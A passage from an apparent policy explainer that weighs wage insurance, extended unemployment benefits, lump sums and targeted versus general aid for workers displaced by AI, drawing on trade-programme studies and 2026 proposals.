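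It lasted for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000 in total. (The limits were slightly higher from 2009 to 2011.)

| Old pay | New pay | Half the gap over two years | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $42,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| $50,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $50,000 | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $120,000 | $96,000 | $24,000 | $0 |

Wage insurance starts when someone takes a new job, which is when unemployment benefits stop. Before the limit applies, a $40,000 offer is worth $45,000 a year to someone who used to earn $50,000. That should make people search harder and accept lower offers. This is helpful if long unemployment damages their prospects, but harmful if it pushes them into poor jobs.

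Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, tested this with records for 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms whose workers had petitioned for trade assistance. They compared people who lost their jobs just before and just after turning 50. The difficulty is that disability insurance also becomes easier to get at 50, which draws some people out of work. The researchers therefore ran the same comparison among workers whose petitions the government had denied, and subtracted:

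$$\text{effect}=(Y_{50+}-Y_{<50})_{\text{approved}}-(Y_{50+}-Y_{<50})_{\text{denied}}$$

Suppose employment is 6 points higher just above age 50 than just below it in the approved group, and 4 points lower in the denied group. The estimated effect of wage insurance is then the difference, 10 points.

Eligibility raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points over the first two years. This effect faded to zero after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned over $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, a gain of about 26% over the $68,630 earned by workers just too young to qualify.

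Nearly all of it came from returning to work sooner, with the first spell without a job about three months shorter. Hyman and colleagues found no sign that eligible workers took worse-paid jobs. Eligible workers also didn't move to growing industries or better employers, which some supporters of wage insurance had hoped they would.

The claims processor in the ten-year example, whose pay fell from $50,000 to $42,000, would receive about $8,000 from the subsidy, or 7% of her total loss. If the subsidy also got her back to work three months earlier, she would earn another $10,500, and the two together would cover about 15% of the loss. Wage insurance on these terms mostly reduces the time out of work and does little about pay that stays low for a decade.

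The researchers estimate that the programme more than paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. This may not hold for a general scheme, because workers in the trade programme could otherwise draw extended benefits for up to three years. Getting them back to work early may have saved the government more than it would for people whose benefits end after six months. In the simulations, the effect on employment didn't depend on those longer benefits, but the savings could be smaller without them.

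Under 0.3% of people who filed new unemployment claims were eligible for the incentive, too few to affect other job seekers' chances of being hired. If millions of displaced office workers had the same incentive, some would get jobs that other applicants would have taken, and the benefit for workers as a whole would be smaller.

A scheme's rules can also determine whether it works. A Canadian experiment covered 75% of the pay gap but required people to find a full-time job within 26 weeks, and it had only modest effects. More than 40% of the eligible Americans who found work took longer than 26 weeks. In Germany, workers had to apply before they started the new job, and few took part.

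For older workers, wage insurance may still be a good alternative to a long training course. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021) used data from Virginia and found that wage insurance and the trade programme's training may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

### Longer benefits or a lump sum?

A government can help displaced workers cover living expenses during a job search, which training and wage insurance don't do, by extending unemployment benefits, raising them, or giving people a lump sum when they lose their jobs. Suppose 1,000 displaced workers can claim $300 a week for up to 26 weeks, and 300 of them are still out of work when the benefits end. If benefits continued for another 13 weeks, those 300 would claim eight more weeks on average.

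| | 13 more weeks of benefits | Lump sum, same budget | Lump sum, same payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who receive money | 300 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average payment | $2,400 | $720 | $2,400 |
| Total cost | $720,000 | $720,000 | $2.4 million |

Extending unemployment benefits costs less than paying a lump sum because the extra money goes only to people with long spells of unemployment, who are often the ones in most trouble. A lump sum goes to every displaced worker, including those who find a new job right away. But it arrives before the household falls behind on its bills, and it doesn't reward anyone for staying out of work. It can also pay for things that weekly benefits can't easily cover, such as a course fee or a deposit on a flat in another city.

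When higher weekly benefits lead people to stay unemployed longer, total spending on benefits rises by a larger percentage than the weekly benefit. The American research on benefits suggests that a 10% increase makes unemployment spells 4% to 8% longer, which would raise total spending by about 14% to 19%.

The Dutch evidence that a month's pay improved job security favours lump sums for people with little cash, while the Brazilian evidence that people spend severance pay quickly favours benefits. A government could instead pay a fixed sum in monthly instalments that continue after the worker finds a job. The money would last longer without weakening the incentive to work, but some would still go to people who didn't need it.

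American households may also lose their health insurance when a worker loses a job. Edwards (2026) calls this the main obstacle to any programme for the long-term unemployed, because people who keep their old plan must pay the employer's share of the premium as well as their own. In the earlier example, Dana had $2,800 in savings and needed $1,400 of it a month. If keeping her insurance cost another $750 a month, her savings would last about five and a half weeks instead of two months.

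The trade programme paid relocation allowances, and Hyman's 2018 study found that its participants were more likely to move to areas with better opportunities. But help for places that lose jobs has hardly been tested fairly. According to Equitable Growth, a fund for American communities that lost jobs under the North American Free Trade Agreement received less than $45 million in total and took over three years to start paying out.

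### What people proposed in 2026

Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes the year's many policy proposals as "a soup, not a plan". Several combine the measures above.

Robert Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* sets out the details and costs of a scheme to protect workers from disruption by AI. Litan has been proposing wage insurance since the 1980s, and some of his earlier plans resembled the trade programme's version.

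The trade programme's figures give a rough idea of what general wage insurance might cost. About 2.5 million Americans a year lost jobs in 2023–25. If two-thirds found work and half of those took a pay cut, about 820,000 people a year would qualify. At the trade programme's average payment of about $5,600 per recipient, covering them would cost $4.6 billion, or $29 per American worker. Higher limits for better-paid workers would raise the cost, and extra tax revenue would offset some of it.

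In its March review, Equitable Growth called for quick aid on a scale that matches the job losses, training for jobs in demand, and more choice for workers about what help they get. Its follow-up, *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*, argues that uncertainty about the pace of job losses is no excuse for failing to enact policies that could help workers now. That argument is persuasive for measures such as better unemployment insurance, which would be useful even if AI displaced few people, but weaker for building a large training system around forecasts of which jobs will grow.

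Anthropic proposes different policies for different levels of unemployment, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. At around 5% unemployment, it proposes investment accounts that people could draw on between jobs, along with wage insurance and training grants. At 10%, it would add automatic extensions of unemployment insurance. These wouldn't have to wait for legislation, but they depend on the national unemployment rate, which could stay low while secretaries and payroll clerks struggled to find work.

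*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, partly to bring more workers into contact with unions. Former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo has raised $500 million for a fund called Raise Us, as she explains in Masters of Scale's *A bipartisan fight for workers in the age of AI*. That is about $2,400 for each of the 208,000 layoffs in the Goldman count, but only $200 for each American displaced in a typical recent year.

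Solon and Gramm object that earlier programmes did little for the workers they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else, and that new ones could leave millions idle. The 2012 evaluation of the trade programme supports their objection about cost. The wage insurance results do not support their concern about idleness, because eligible people went back to work sooner.

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours repairing unemployment insurance over creating new programmes. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* responds to such proposals with evidence that the system already falls short, including 2026 data in which benefit claims did not rise when unemployment did. Longer benefits would help people who now receive none only if access improved first.

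### Should aid go only to workers displaced by AI?

Limiting wage insurance to workers in vulnerable occupations would cut the rough cost estimate from $4.6 billion to about $185 million a year. This assumes that these occupations, which employ about 4% of American workers, have a proportionate share of job losses. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that policies should be targeted because AI's effects will be uneven.

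But most people who need help work in other occupations. Suppose that 30% of people displaced from vulnerable occupations suffer severe, lasting losses, compared with 20% of everyone else:

| | Vulnerable occupations | All other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced each year | 100,000 | 2.4 million |
| Severe losses | 30,000 | 480,000 |

Under these assumptions, a programme for vulnerable occupations would reach only 6% of the people with severe losses, and 70% of the people it helped would not have severe losses. Targeting would work better if AI displaced a much larger share of secretaries and clerks than of other workers, but it would still miss the roughly 30 million people in less exposed jobs who have just as little adaptive capacity.

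A programme could instead help anyone who lost a job because of AI, whatever their occupation. Trade Adjustment Assistance took this approach to jobs lost to imports, and its record is poor. Equitable Growth reports that the government approved none of the 26 applications it received in the programme's first six years. The approval rate reached 81% in 1980, then fell below 15% in the next two years under a new administration. Even successful applicants often waited months or years for help. Competition from China may have eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year from 2004 to 2006.

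Hyman's 2018 study is evidence of the problem, since its method worked only because the outcome of a petition depended so much on which official handled it. These officials could demand confidential company records, but Hyman and colleagues note that the officials still needed considerable discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of automation.

Proving that AI caused a layoff would probably be harder than proving that imports did. Imports appear in trade statistics, but a firm might cut its claims department after buying new software, losing customers and merging with a rival in the same year. If workers got extra help when AI was blamed for their layoffs, they and their employers would also have a reason to blame it.

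Equitable Growth suggests that everyone displaced from certain high-risk occupations should be eligible automatically. That would be much faster, because nobody would have to prove what caused the job loss. But officials would still have to decide which occupations to include. If they used Manning and Aguirre's cut-off, a laid-off general office clerk would qualify and an insurance claims clerk would not, even though their scores differ by only 0.08 and have large margins of error.

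It is also hard to justify giving a financial analyst replaced by AI more help than a cook whose restaurant closed. For these reasons, Equitable Growth would make most aid available to all displaced workers and add support for those with particular difficulties. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job for any reason.

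General aid with a supplement seems the better choice on this evidence, even though it costs more. Cash benefits and wage insurance could depend on what a person has lost, which officials can check from pay records without asking why the job ended. Lists of vulnerable occupations would be more useful before layoffs, for deciding where to offer career advice and training. If a list were wrong, some secretaries would get advice they didn't need, but no one would lose benefits because of their job title.
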